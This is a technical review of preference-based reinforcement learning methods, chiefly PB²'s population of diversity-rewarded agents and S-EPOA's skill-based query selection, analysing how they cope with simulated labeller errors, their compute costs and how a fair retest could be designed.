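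$$I(S;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z|s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average bonus before multiplying by $\lambda$. Training the discriminator brings this lower bound closer to the true mutual information, and training the agents to visit different states raises the mutual information itself. In PB², the anchor follows the learned reward, and only the explorers are trained to visit different states, both from the anchor and from each other.

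According to *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021), the average reward also estimates the logarithm of the effective number of skills. Suppose that in every state the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.8 to one of three agents and 0.1 to each of the others, and that its top choice is correct in four fifths of states. The agents receive a reward of 0.88 when it is correct and −1.20 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.46. Since $e^{0.46}$ is about 1.6, the population counts as only 1.6 fully distinct agents, even though the discriminator usually identifies them correctly.

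Eysenbach and colleagues found that an older method, which also learned how often to practise each skill, soon practised only a few of them. DIAYN avoids this problem by choosing all skills equally often. PB² avoids it too, because every agent keeps training and contributes equally to the discriminator's data.

DIAYN uses a single network for all its skills. Driss and colleagues instead gave each agent its own network so that the agents could learn independently and have different roles, and so that the anchor could replace an explorer whose behaviour had deteriorated.

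### The gate and its problem with negative returns

An agent rewarded only for being different might stop doing the task. The gate, which PB² adapts from a method called SMERL, is meant to prevent this. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced SMERL for a different purpose, which was to teach a robot several good ways of doing one task so that it could switch if an obstacle or a failed motor ruled out its usual one. SMERL gives the agent DIAYN's reward only when its return is within a fixed distance of the best possible return. In most of the paper's tests, this worked at least as well as always adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward.

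Kumar and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent on the true reward to estimate the best possible return. PbRL has no true reward to train on, so PB² uses the anchor's return under the current reward model. This standard is easy to obtain and changes with the labels, but it is only as good as the reward model. An explorer that behaves much better can lose its bonus if the model scores that behaviour too low.

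At $\alpha=0.9$ and an anchor return of 100, the gate opens at 90. An explorer with a return of 95 gets the bonus, while one with 85 trains on the learned reward alone until it improves. But if the anchor's return is −100, the gate opens at −90, so an explorer has to beat the anchor by 10 to get the bonus.

Negative returns are possible because the reward model's output ranges from −1 to 1, and preferences do not determine where zero lies. Subtracting 0.2 from every predicted reward lowers a return of 100 over 1,000 steps to −100 without affecting the fit to the labels. The same shift lowers an explorer's return from 95 to −105, which closes a gate that had been open to it and so switches off the mechanism that makes the agents differ.

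Subtracting a fixed slack, as SMERL's formula does, would avoid the problem. With a slack of 10, the gate would open at 90 for an anchor return of 100 and at −110 for an anchor return of −100. However, the slack must be positive. Kumar and colleagues set it to a tenth of the ordinary agent's return in their robot tasks, but in one of these tasks the reward is minus the distance to a goal, so the return is negative. The rule makes sense there only if the slack is a tenth of the return's absolute value.

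### Copying, pausing and limiting the bonus

Each new round of labels changes the reward that all three agents are trained to maximise. An explorer that has drifted towards unusual behaviour may then be far from any behaviour that the updated reward model scores highly. Copying the anchor's policy and critic to both explorers gives them a competent starting point and stops the bonus from pulling them further from the task with each round.

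The copying also removes the differences that the bonus has just produced between the policies. Only the replay buffers stay separate. If an explorer has found a better route through a maze, it loses the policy that found it but keeps the recorded steps, with updated rewards, and can relearn the route from them. The anchor never receives those steps, so it has to find the route itself, guided only by the reward model.

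No agent receives the bonus for about 5,000 steps after each update, so all three can adapt to the new reward before the explorers begin to separate again. During this pause, the discriminator trains only on recent states so that its estimates reflect the current policies. At other times, half of its training states are recent.

In the walking and running tasks, the bonus is active for the 15,000 steps that remain after the pause, out of 20,000 between rounds. This gives each agent 15 episodes with the bonus. If queries come from each agent's latest ten episodes, the window QPA uses in most tasks, every clip is recorded after the bonus has been active for at least 5,000 steps. The explorers start each round as copies of the anchor, but they have some time to diverge before the labeller sees them.

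In the navigation tasks, the pause takes up more of the interval between rounds. With 10,000 steps between rounds, a 5,000-step pause leaves the bonus on for half the interval. With 2,000, the pause would outlast the interval and the bonus would stay off until the questions ended. Driss and colleagues describe 5,000 steps as typical, so they may have used a shorter pause in these tasks. The same problem would occur on the Quadruped with a round every 5,000 steps.

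On the Cheetah, the 100 queries run out after ten rounds, or roughly 200,000 steps. For the remaining 300,000 steps, the explorers can keep diverging without further copying, but their behaviour no longer affects the labels.

PB² also normalises the discriminator's output with running statistics and then clips it to between −2 and 2. Clipping matters most for penalties, because the raw value cannot exceed 1.10 but has no lower bound. For example, it is −3.5 when the discriminator gives the right agent a probability of 0.01. With $\lambda=0.25$, the clipped bonus is at most 0.5 in either direction, half the largest possible learned reward. The navigation tasks use $\lambda=0.5$, so the bonus there can be as large as the largest possible learned reward.

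Normalising can also enlarge tiny differences. Just after the copying, the discriminator might give the right agent a probability of 0.35 in half of the states and 0.32 in the other half, which makes the raw values about 0.05 and −0.04. If normalising means subtracting the running average and dividing by the running standard deviation, as is common, these values become 1 and −1. The explorer then gains or loses 0.25 per step, almost as much as the raw bonus for perfect recognition. This probably helps identical agents to separate, but the direction may depend on chance.

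### Different rewards instead of a bonus

Another way to obtain different behaviour is to train each agent on its own guess about what the labeller wants. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) do this for problems with a small number of states and actions. Their method keeps a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible reward function given the answers so far, and another for how the environment responds to actions. Each query takes four steps:

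1. Draw two reward functions at random, each with its own model of the environment.
2. Calculate the best policy for each draw.
3. Run each policy once and ask the labeller which run is better.
4. Update both distributions.

When the labeller's answers leave much uncertainty, the two draws tend to differ, and so do the policies. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike. The variety among policies therefore depends on how much the program still has to learn about the labeller, whereas PB²'s bonus pushes agents apart whether or not their differences are relevant to anyone's preferences.

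Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with high probability, both policies converge to the best one. The regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally, eventually grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that a labeller's accuracy rises linearly with the difference in return. PB²'s simulated labeller doesn't fit this assumption because it has a sharp threshold. Because both policies converge to the same behaviour, late queries compare runs that are nearly alike.

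The test problems were much simpler than controlling a walking robot. One of them, RiverSwim, has six states and two actions. An agent quickly finds a small reward there, which can distract it from a larger one further away. Most versions of the method did better on RiverSwim with slightly noisy labels than with nearly perfect ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that the agent found it harder to escape the small reward when the labels were nearly perfect.

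For neural networks, the obvious equivalent is to train an ensemble of reward models and give each agent one. Driss and colleagues say this is not enough because the models can learn much the same reward map, as in their navigation task.

The methods differ in how they treat behaviour that nobody has labelled. In the small problems, the method stores a separate reward estimate for each action in each state, and its uncertainty about an untried action stays high. Eventually a draw gives that action a high reward and the policy tries it, which the convergence proof relies on. In an ensemble, however, all the networks can score a behaviour such as upright running too low, leaving no agent with a reason to try it. A discriminator can still reward an explorer for running when the other two agents slide, as long as the gate is open.

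### Differences that a person cannot see

PB² assumes that if a discriminator can tell agents apart, a person will find their clips easy to compare. This does not follow, because the discriminator receives exact numbers for every joint and can tell agents apart by a very small difference if it is consistent. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that such a difference makes two skills distinguishable but not necessarily meaningfully different.

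Suppose two explorers control the Cheetah, one running at about 5 metres per second and the other at 5.2. If each explorer's speed has a standard deviation of 0.05, a discriminator that splits the states at 5.1 will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, so both explorers earn nearly the full bonus. Yet their clips have true returns of 25 and 26, which are close enough that PB²'s labeller guesses at $\epsilon=0.05$, and a person could easily miss the difference.

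*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains why maximising mutual information can produce agents that differ only slightly. Mutual information measures how reliably the state identifies the agent, not how far apart the states are. Once the discriminator is certain, moving ten times as far adds no reward. Small differences are usually easier to learn, so training tends to find those first. In the paper's experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, DIAYN learned to hold various postures on the spot instead of walking.

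Eysenbach and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their Ant learned to jump and to walk along curves. Their version of DIAYN differed from the one used by Park and colleagues, who identified skills by continuous values as well as by separate numbers. PB² gives each agent a separate number, but the formula does not guarantee the more varied result.

Scoring single states makes the easy solution more attractive, because an explorer can collect the bonus a thousand times in a 1,000-step run for the same slight tilt of the body. Kumar and colleagues justify scoring single states by stating that the mutual information of the states, summed over a run, never exceeds that of the whole run. This is true of the average but not of the sum. With three perfectly recognisable agents, the sum over 1,000 steps would be about 1,100 nats, while the whole run can contain at most 1.10 nats of information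 about which agent produced it.

### Making differences larger or more visible

Two parts of PB² work against trivial differences. The first is the learned reward. Once the reward model scores walking highly, an explorer that only poses on the spot will fall below the gate. This protection is weak at the start, when the reward model has had little training.

The other is soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions. Eysenbach and colleagues included it in DIAYN because agents that act randomly must differ more for the discriminator to tell them apart. In the Cheetah example, raising the standard deviation of the speeds from 0.05 to 0.5 would make the discriminator wrong about 42 per cent of the time. To bring its errors back to 2 per cent, the explorers would have to differ by 2 metres per second. Their clips would then have true returns of, say, 25 and 35, and the labeller would answer correctly.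 How much random actions vary the speed depends on the task and the bonus's weight.

SMERL's results show that a discriminator can produce differences that matter in practice. In one Cheetah task, SMERL learned five behaviours, with returns ranging from −133 to −72 under normal conditions. When a strong force briefly pushed on a joint, the behaviour that had scored lowest became the best of the five, with a return of −284, while the one that had scored highest fell to −670. These behaviours differed physically, but the experiment did not test whether a person would see the difference in a two-second clip.

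The open-square navigation task cannot expose the problem because its state is only the agent's position, so any difference the discriminator can use is also visible on a map. The Cheetah's state has 17 numbers and the Quadruped's has 78, which gives the discriminator many more ways to tell apart agents that look alike. The clear pictures of three agents spreading across a square are therefore weak evidence about walking robots.

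One remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the position of the Ant's centre of mass, so skills had to move the body to different places. A designer could similarly restrict PB²'s discriminator to speed and posture. But Park and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide in advance which features matter, and the agents have no incentive to vary anything else. Designers use PbRL partly to avoid such decisions.

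Park and colleagues instead reward the distance an agent moves through the space of states, with a different direction for each skill. This rules out tiny variations, but distance is also an imperfect measure of what people notice. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) argues that ordinary distance weights every number in the state equally, so a large change may have little to do with the behaviour anyone wants.

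*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) proposes a more direct use of human judgement. A labeller names the kind of behaviour in a clip, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns these categories, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that fits them. These categories are closer to what people see than a discriminator's, but labelling takes human time, and the experiments relied on simulated labellers. The researchers also had to choose the relevant categories in advance.

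*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) measures visible variety by having a vision-language model describe each skill from video, then averaging the distances between the descriptions. On the Ant, the paper's method, which uses games to guide skill learning, scored about twice as high as the best of three baselines, including DIAYN. Skills that a discriminator can separate may therefore still look similar enough to get similar descriptions. The score depends on which details the model describes, but it could be applied to PB²'s clips without human labels.

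### Differences that do not change the return

Agents that look completely different may still have equal returns, and PB²'s simulated labeller then has no basis for choosing between them. SMERL was meant to find several behaviours with nearly the same high return. This is useful for a robot that may need an alternative, but it produces pairs with little difference in return for the labeller to judge by.

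The gate makes pairs with similar returns more likely. At $\alpha=0.9$, an explorer keeps its bonus if its learned return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's. If the learned reward were proportional to the true one, the true return of an explorer within the gate would usually differ from the anchor's by less than 10 per cent, unless the explorer did better than the anchor. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the labeller guesses whenever two returns differ by less than 10 per cent. Some pairs would still be clear, because single segments vary more than averages over whole episodes, but training different agents would not by itself make most comparisons easy.

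The population helps more when the reward model is wrong. If the model gives about the same score to a Cheetah that slides and one that runs upright, an explorer can run while the anchor slides and still stay within the gate. The labeller then compares the two, and the answer corrects the model. Such mistakes should be most common early in training. As the model improves, an explorer that stays within the gate has a true return closer to the anchor's, so the labeller again finds the two harder to compare.

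## How well the population method withstands labelling errors

When the simulated labeller makes no mistakes, PB² scores about as well as QPA, the single-agent method whose queries cover only recent behaviour. When the labeller guesses on close pairs, PB² does better, and on one walking task its return is almost twice QPA's. The reason for the gain is less certain, because Driss and colleagues did not count how many close pairs each method showed the labeller.

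### Walking and running

The main tests use the DMControl tasks Cheetah run, Quadruped walk, Walker run and Walker walk. Budgets range from 100 to 1,000 queries, and the labeller's similarity threshold ε is 0, 0.05 or 0.1. PB² uses the same policy and reward networks as QPA, and the baselines use their official code.

In their June 2025 preprint, Driss and colleagues compared PB² with PEBBLE, RUNE and QPA over five runs each. The revised version, which they presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026, has ten runs per method on DMControl and two more baselines. RIME filters out suspected labelling errors, and the other baseline uses posterior sampling, in which the agent acts on a randomly drawn guess about the labeller's reward.

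With perfect labels, PB² and QPA performed comparably. The largest reported difference is in Walker walking at ε = 0.1, where PB² reached a return of about 750, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. PB² also had a notable lead on the Quadruped. Driss and colleagues do not highlight a similar gap for the Cheetah or for Walker running.

The difference of 350 on the Walker is unlikely to be luck. With ten runs per method, it is more than twice its standard error if the standard deviation of returns between runs is below about 390. In the tests by Li and colleagues, who also trained the Walker on faulty labels, the standard deviation never exceeded 230. But this is the most favourable of 12 comparisons (four tasks at three values of ε), so it overstates the typical gain.

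In tests by Hu and colleagues with the same 100 queries and a perfect labeller, QPA scored 803 on this task and PEBBLE scored 389. With a labeller who guesses at ε = 0.1, QPA's return is about half lower than that, and PEBBLE's only about a tenth lower. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs come from different experiments and PEBBLE's score was lower to begin with. Still, it fits the idea that close pairs are the cause, since PEBBLE's older clips give its pairs more contrast.

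The posterior-sampling baseline behaved much like QPA. This supports the view that different guesses about the reward do not produce different behaviour if the guesses mostly agree.

The abstract of the 2026 version describes PB² as considerably more robust to noisy evaluators. This claim is broader than the evidence, because the simulated labeller errs only on close pairs. A population offers no obvious protection against errors that can occur on any pair, such as those made by B-Pref's Mistake labeller.

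### Cleaner labels or more experience

Driss and colleagues attribute the gain to queries that are easier to judge. The program that simulates the labeller could easily have counted its guesses, and Mu and colleagues reported such a count for their own tests. There is no such count for PB², so the explanation rests on the final returns.

A rough calculation suggests that the population may not remove many guesses late in training. Suppose a single agent's segments have an average return of 40 with a standard deviation of 3. At ε = 0.1, the labeller guesses when two segments' returns differ by less than about 4, which happens in about 65 per cent of random pairs. If a population instead has two agents averaging 40 and one averaging 36, the lowest that the gate would allow if the learned reward matched the true one, the share of guesses falls to about 57 per cent.

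Eight additional informative answers might not be enough to double a return. The agents may differ far more than this in the early rounds, when the reward model is poor and the gate is a weak constraint. One informative answer about an unfamiliar kind of movement may also be worth several about a familiar one. Counting the guesses in each round would help distinguish these possibilities.

Extra experience is another possible cause. Each of the three agents takes 500,000 steps, for a total of 1.5 million, and Driss and colleagues do not state that they gave the baselines the same total. The agents also practise separately before the first query, for a total of 27,000 steps compared with 9,000 for a single agent. If each agent contributes its last ten episodes, queries come from 30 recent episodes instead of 10. Some of the variety would therefore exist even without a bonus for being different.

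Extra experience alone probably does not explain the Walker result, although a wider choice of clips might. Extra experience should also help when the labels are perfect, yet PB² had no clear lead over QPA at ε = 0, and the explorers' experience can help the anchor only through the shared reward model.

The preprint does not specify whether the reported return is the anchor's, the best agent's or the average of all three. Choosing the best of three equally good agents by true return would raise the expected score by about 0.85 standard deviations, or 85 points if the standard deviation of the agents' returns is 100. In real use, the true reward isn't available for choosing the best agent, so the anchor's return is the fairest measure.

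### Twenty queries or fewer

The navigation tests measure how well the methods explore with very few labels. Driss and colleagues give no value of ε for these tests, so the results are not evidence about labelling errors. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over five runs, and higher returns are better.

| Task | Queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
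| Open square | 2 | −504 ± 73 | −521 ± 67 | −472 ± 62 | −450 ± 81 |
| Open square | 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −205 ± 110 |
| Open square | 8 | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 | −251 ± 82 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 |
| Maze | 4 | 64 ± 48 | 36 ± 42 | 62 ± 49 | 72 ± 46 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 |
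| Maze | 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 58 ± 38 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 66 ± 39 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 |

In the open square, PB² is well ahead of QPA at four and six queries. With only five runs, these leads of about 2.5 and 1.9 standard errors are suggestive. PEBBLE is almost level with PB² at six queries, and QPA is slightly ahead at ten. In the 2026 version, the posterior-sampling baseline also leads PB² at ten queries. A population therefore seems to help most in the first few rounds on this task, before the other methods catch up.

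At six queries, QPA's standard deviation is about 160, more than three times PB²'s. With so few labels, some of QPA's runs probably went well while others went badly wrong. PB² may help mainly by preventing the bad runs, which would be valuable to someone who can train only once, but five runs are too few to be sure.

The first row for each task shows how much luck can affect the scores. According to Driss and colleagues, these scores follow a first round of random queries, before the differences between the methods have much effect. Yet PB² already leads QPA by 28 in the maze. After 20 queries it leads by 35 and the runs vary less, so the later lead is better evidence.

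Between four and eight queries in the maze, every method got worse, and PB² fell the furthest, to last place. Its standard deviation was 4, so all five runs did almost equally badly. Copying the anchor to both explorers may have contributed, because it gives all three agents the same mistake when the first labels make the reward model inaccurate. PB² then recovered to 132 by 16 queries, which is consistent with the trajectories, where its agents leave the wrong part of the maze.

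The table contains 24 comparisons between PB² and another method, excluding the first row for each task. PB² leads by more than two standard errors in six of them and never trails by that much. Chance alone would produce about one such lead, so the pattern favours PB², although most differences are inconclusive. But the comparisons share the same few PB² runs, so one lucky set of runs could produce several of these leads.

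### Which parts of the method matter

Driss and colleagues varied the weight of the diversity bonus, λ, from 0 to 1 in the Walker walking task with 100 queries. Values from 0.1 to 0.25 worked best, with 0.25 slightly ahead. Performance was lower with no bonus and with λ = 1.

The run without a bonus is an especially useful control. It has three agents, three buffers and three times the experience, but the agents are not rewarded for differing, and copying the anchor after each round keeps their policies close. Adding a bonus improved the result, so more experience cannot account for the whole gain. The control would be more informative about labelling errors if Driss and colleagues had stated ε for it or plotted QPA beside it.

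Driss and colleagues also tried populations of two to five agents on the same task. Three or four agents gave the best final performance. Two did well early on but ended lower, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of the agents' clips. With two agents, only half of all random pairs compare different agents. Five agents were no better than four, perhaps because ten queries per round give too few labels about each agent's behaviour.

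Another experiment, on three DMControl tasks, tested PB² without copying the anchor or without restricting queries to recent clips. Without copying, performance dropped noticeably, particularly late in training. Drawing queries from all stored behaviour had a smaller effect, and PB² remained competitive on some tasks. In a population, clips from other agents may supply some of the variety that a single agent can get only from its own past behaviour.

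Variety among the agents does not fully explain the method's results, because copying also matters, even though it makes the agents alike at the start of every round. The best results seem to come from brief departures from a shared, competent policy. This limits what the method can find, because an explorer has only one interval between rounds to develop an unfamiliar movement into behaviour worth showing.

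These settings may favour PB² slightly in the main comparison. Driss and colleagues used λ = 0.25 for all the walking and running tasks. This value worked best on Walker walking, where PB² has its largest reported lead. If they chose λ from that experiment, they tuned PB² on a task they also used to test it. Using one value for all four tasks limits the advantage, and they suggest that tuning λ for each task could improve PB² further.

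### Does the gate guarantee single-agent performance?

The gate withholds the bonus from explorers that fall too far behind the anchor. In the 2026 version, Driss and colleagues argue that this guarantees performance at least as good as a single agent's. In the worst case, the user could discard the explorers and keep the anchor, which never earns the bonus.

The weaker results at λ = 1 are hard to reconcile with this argument. If the explorers could not harm the anchor, a larger bonus would waste computing time without lowering the anchor's return. The experiment suggests that the gate does not stop the bonus from doing damage, although it does not strictly disprove the guarantee, because Driss and colleagues do not compare the λ = 1 runs with QPA.

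The explorers can affect the anchor through the labels. If the program draws equal numbers of clips from the three agents and pairs them at random, about one query in nine compares two anchor clips, and four in nine include no anchor clip. A QPA agent with the same number of labels gets all of them on its own recent behaviour. When the explorers do something irrelevant to the task, many of the labels go to behaviour that the anchor will never use. QPA also did worse when some of its labels went to older behaviour.

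The gate also withdraws the bonus only after an explorer's recent average has fallen, so it does not directly prevent bad behaviour. At λ = 1, the clipped bonus can reach 2 per step, twice the largest possible learned reward, so an explorer may give up a lot of the learned reward before the gate closes. The explorer's clips from that period can still appear in queries.

Even a perfect gate would protect only the learned return. Suppose the anchor and an explorer both score 100 under the reward model, but their true returns are far below what a single agent would have achieved with better labels. The population has then done worse even though the gate worked as intended. A guarantee against this would require the anchor's reward model to be at least as accurate as the one a single agent would have learned, which the gate's formula does not ensure.

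### Labels against computing time

PB² takes much longer to run than the baselines. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, Driss and colleagues report about 20 minutes per navigation run, compared with 5 minutes for the baselines, and 7 to 21 hours on DMControl, compared with 30 minutes to 2 hours. They put the increase at three to four times, which matches the navigation times but not the DMControl times, where the shortest PB² time is 14 times the shortest baseline time and the longest is more than ten times the longest baseline time.

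Training the agents one after another accounts for part of the computing time. Driss and colleagues expect parallel training to reduce this, and they argue that human answers are usually scarcer than computing time anyway. They left out the Meta-World manipulation tasks because these often need 2,000 to 3,000 queries, which they judged unrealistic for a human labeller.

For tasks like the Cheetah, needing fewer labels saves little time. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, one person can answer 100 queries in five to eight minutes. If QPA needed 200 queries to match PB² with an unreliable labeller, PB² would save less than ten minutes of labelling but take at least five more hours of computing. The saving would matter much more if each answer required a specialist, a long clip or a trial on a real robot.

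Slow training also keeps the labeller waiting. Ten rounds of questions spread over the first 200,000 steps would take nearly three hours at PB²'s fastest reported speed, with about 17 minutes between rounds. With the fastest baseline, the same rounds would take about 12 minutes, so the labeller could answer them in one sitting.

Driss and colleagues did not measure how many additional queries QPA would need to match PB². With that number, readers could compare the cost of those queries with the cost of PB²'s extra computing and determine whether PB² saves money.

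### What a fair retest needs

No independent replication of PB² seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the closest outside work, Li and colleagues trained RIME, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, but not PB², with errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs. Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA, their skill-based method, with a labeller who guesses on close pairs, but did not include QPA as a baseline. The published results therefore do not show how S-EPOA, QPA and PB² rank under the same labeller.

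PB² would also face a harder comparison against newer single-agent methods. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree with Driss and colleagues that asking only about current behaviour can make the guidance too local. Their method, PoLiCER, keeps one agent and selectively resets its reward model and critic. They report that it consistently outperforms existing methods on walking and manipulation tasks. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also uses a single agent, and addresses the narrow range of behaviour covered by the labelled clips.

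An error filter such as RIME is not necessarily the strongest rival. In Li and colleagues' tests, RIME was not the best method in 94 per cent of cases on the Cheetah, 63 per cent on the Walker and 56 per cent on the Quadruped. RUNE, which has no filter, tended to be the most stable of the four methods.

A retest should first separate the effects that PB² combines. Five versions would do most of the work:

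- QPA with its usual 500,000 steps.
- QPA with 1.5 million steps and queries spread over the whole run, to match PB²'s total experience.
- Three agents with no diversity bonus.
- PB² with every query comparing two clips from the same agent.
- PB² as published.

The fourth version keeps the varied agents and removes only the comparisons between them. If it did as well as the published method, contrast within a pair would not be the reason for the gain. If it did no better than QPA, that would strongly support the explanation by Driss and colleagues. Each version should get the same number of queries and be scored by the anchor's true return.

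The program should also record, for every round, how many pairs compared different agents, how many the labeller guessed and how many labels were wrong. A further run could remove PB²'s supposed advantage by making the labeller guess on the closest 40 per cent of pairs in each round, however large the gaps. Both methods would then receive about the same share of wrong labels, so any lead PB² kept would have to come from better exploration or from errors that do less harm.

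Tests need to vary the rule that determines when the labeller errs. PB²'s labeller errs based on how similar the returns are, not how similar the behaviours look. A test using this rule could therefore understate the benefit of agents that look different but have equal returns, or overstate the benefit of differences in return that nobody can see.

Li and colleagues provide two other rules that would suit a retest, besides the one for clips with similar states and actions. One compresses each clip with a neural network and measures the distance between the compressed versions. The other, a hybrid, targets pairs with similar predicted returns as well as similar states and actions. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the hybrid gave lower returns than evenly spread errors on all three DMControl robots. On the Quadruped, the return was 326 with the hybrid and 575 with evenly spread errors. The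 standard deviations there were about 180 and 270 over five runs, so that difference could be due to chance, but the hybrid puts errors on the kind of pair that PB² is supposed to avoid.

Driss and colleagues used no human labellers, but a first test with people would take little time. The researchers could save the queries that QPA and PB² generate during training, mix them, and show them to people who don't know which method produced which pair. If people label 67 per cent of QPA's pairs correctly and 80 per cent of PB²'s, about 180 answers per method would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At three to five seconds each, all 360 answers would take one person at most half an hour. Several people should take part, and showing them some pairs twice would let the researchers measure their consistency without relying on the hand-written reward.

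That experiment would show whether the population produces easier questions, but not whether those questions lead to better agents. To test that, researchers would have to collect labels from people while the agents train, and report skipped pairs and total labelling time for each method.

If returns in the open square vary as much as they did after six queries, detecting a true difference of 100 in return between PB² and QPA with 80 per cent probability would take about 22 runs of each. At the reported speeds, that is roughly nine hours on one processor. DMControl takes far more computing time, so it would make sense to choose λ and the population size on one task, fix them, and use the remaining time on other tasks. The 2026 version gives the address of the code.

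## Skill-based and evolutionary ways to obtain varied behaviour

PB² gets varied clips by training three agents side by side. S-EPOA, the skill-based method, gets them from a single agent that learns a range of movements before anyone answers a question. Evolutionary methods keep many candidate solutions and alter them at random. Several also use human judgements, mostly to search more widely and rarely to give people easier questions.

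### One policy with many skills

In S-EPOA, the policy network receives a skill vector $z$ of ten numbers along with the state, so the rule for choosing actions becomes $\pi(a|s,z)$. Different vectors should produce different movements. To teach them, the program first lets the agent practise without labels, using random skill vectors and this reward at each step:

$$r^{\text{int}}=\phi(s)^{\top}z-\beta\log p(s')$$

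The learned function $\phi$ turns a state into another vector of ten numbers, scaled to length 1 like $z$. The first term is highest when the two vectors point the same way, so each skill draws the agent towards different states. The second term rewards a next state $s'$ that the agent has rarely visited, as measured by the distance to its nearest neighbours, much as in PEBBLE. Mu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5. They took this reward from the skill-discovery method APS and got similar results with two others, DIAYN and CIC.

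Once labelling begins, another network, $R_\theta(z)$, learns to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much learned reward a whole run with skill $z$ would earn. At the end of each episode, the program draws 50 random skill vectors and gives the agent the one with the highest prediction. The policy then trains on the learned reward alone.

The same predictions help to choose queries. The program draws candidate pairs at random, notes the skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ that produced the two clips, and computes

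$$I=\big(1+|R_\theta(z_0)-R_\theta(z_1)|\big)\,\big(1+V\big)$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the reward ensemble's predicted preferences, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Scores can range from 1 to 4, and the labeller gets the pairs with the highest scores.

Suppose two skills have predicted returns of 0.80 and 0.75, and the ensemble disagrees about their clips as much as about any pair, so $V=1$. The score is $1.05\times 2=2.10$. A second pair has predicted returns of 0.80 and 0.10 and $V=0.4$, which gives a score of $1.70\times 1.4=2.38$. Choosing by disagreement alone would select the first pair, but S-EPOA selects the second.

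The rule makes close pairs less likely to be selected but does not exclude them. If the variance of the second pair fell to 0.2, its score would be 2.04 and the close pair would be selected. The variance factor also retains the bias described in Proposition 1, where disagreement favours pairs with similar returns, so the two factors often oppose each other.

Another weakness is that $R_\theta$ predicts the learned reward, not the true one. If the reward model gives a sliding Cheetah and a running one equal scores, the difference is zero, so the first factor does not favour this comparison, even though it would be easy to label and would correct the model.

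### How many guesses the rule avoids

Mu and colleagues counted how often their simulated labeller could tell the two behaviours apart at $\epsilon=0.3$. The table gives these shares and the resulting shares of wrong labels, assuming that half of the guesses are wrong.

| Task | Told apart, chosen by disagreement | Told apart, chosen by S-EPOA | Wrong labels, disagreement | Wrong labels, S-EPOA |
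|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% | 34% | 26% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% | 38% | 27% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% | 37% | 36% |

The method reduces the number of wrong labels from about 380 to about 270 with the 1,000 queries that Mu and colleagues allowed for the Walker, and from about 745 to about 715 with 2,000 queries for Quadruped running. Even in the best case, more than a quarter of the labels are still wrong. The method nearly doubles the number of informative answers on the Walker but hardly changes it on the Quadruped, where skills with different predicted returns may still have had similar true returns.

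The test also suits S-EPOA because this labeller guesses when the returns of two whole runs are close, and $R_\theta$ estimates the return of a whole run. S-EPOA therefore selects pairs by almost the same quantity that determines whether the labeller errs. A labeller that compared the returns of only the clips, as PB²'s does, might guess more often on the same pairs.

Mu and colleagues also labelled some of the chosen pairs themselves. On DMControl tasks, they gave 20 labels in each of three runs for S-EPOA and three other methods, and their labels matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs. With only 60 labels per method on each task, a difference between true match rates of 70 and 85 per cent would be just two standard errors.

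### Clearer questions or a head start

In the main tests, Mu and colleagues compared S-EPOA with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME over five runs each, using the same kind of labeller on the four tasks in the table and on three Meta-World tasks. S-EPOA did better than the others in most cases. The query budgets were large, at 30,000 for each Meta-World task and 1,000 for the Cheetah, ten times PB²'s budget.

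The agent also had far more pretraining than the agents it was compared with. Its skill pretraining took 500,000 steps for the Cheetah, the Walker and two of the Meta-World tasks, and 1,000,000 steps for the Quadruped and the door-opening task. PEBBLE's pretraining took 9,000 steps.

The ablations suggest that pretraining matters more than the choice of queries, at least on the Quadruped. In the running task at $\epsilon=0.3$, pretraining improved results considerably whether the program chose queries by skill or by disagreement. Choosing by skill brought a further gain, but it reduced the share of wrong labels on this task by less than 2 percentage points, which seems too little to explain a marked improvement.

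S-EPOA also learned faster and reached better final performance on the same task when the labeller made no mistakes. Mu and colleagues attribute this to distinguishable skills. A simpler explanation is that a four-legged robot is hard to control and S-EPOA had already practised for a million steps. Giving PEBBLE a million steps of its own novelty-seeking practice would help distinguish the two explanations.

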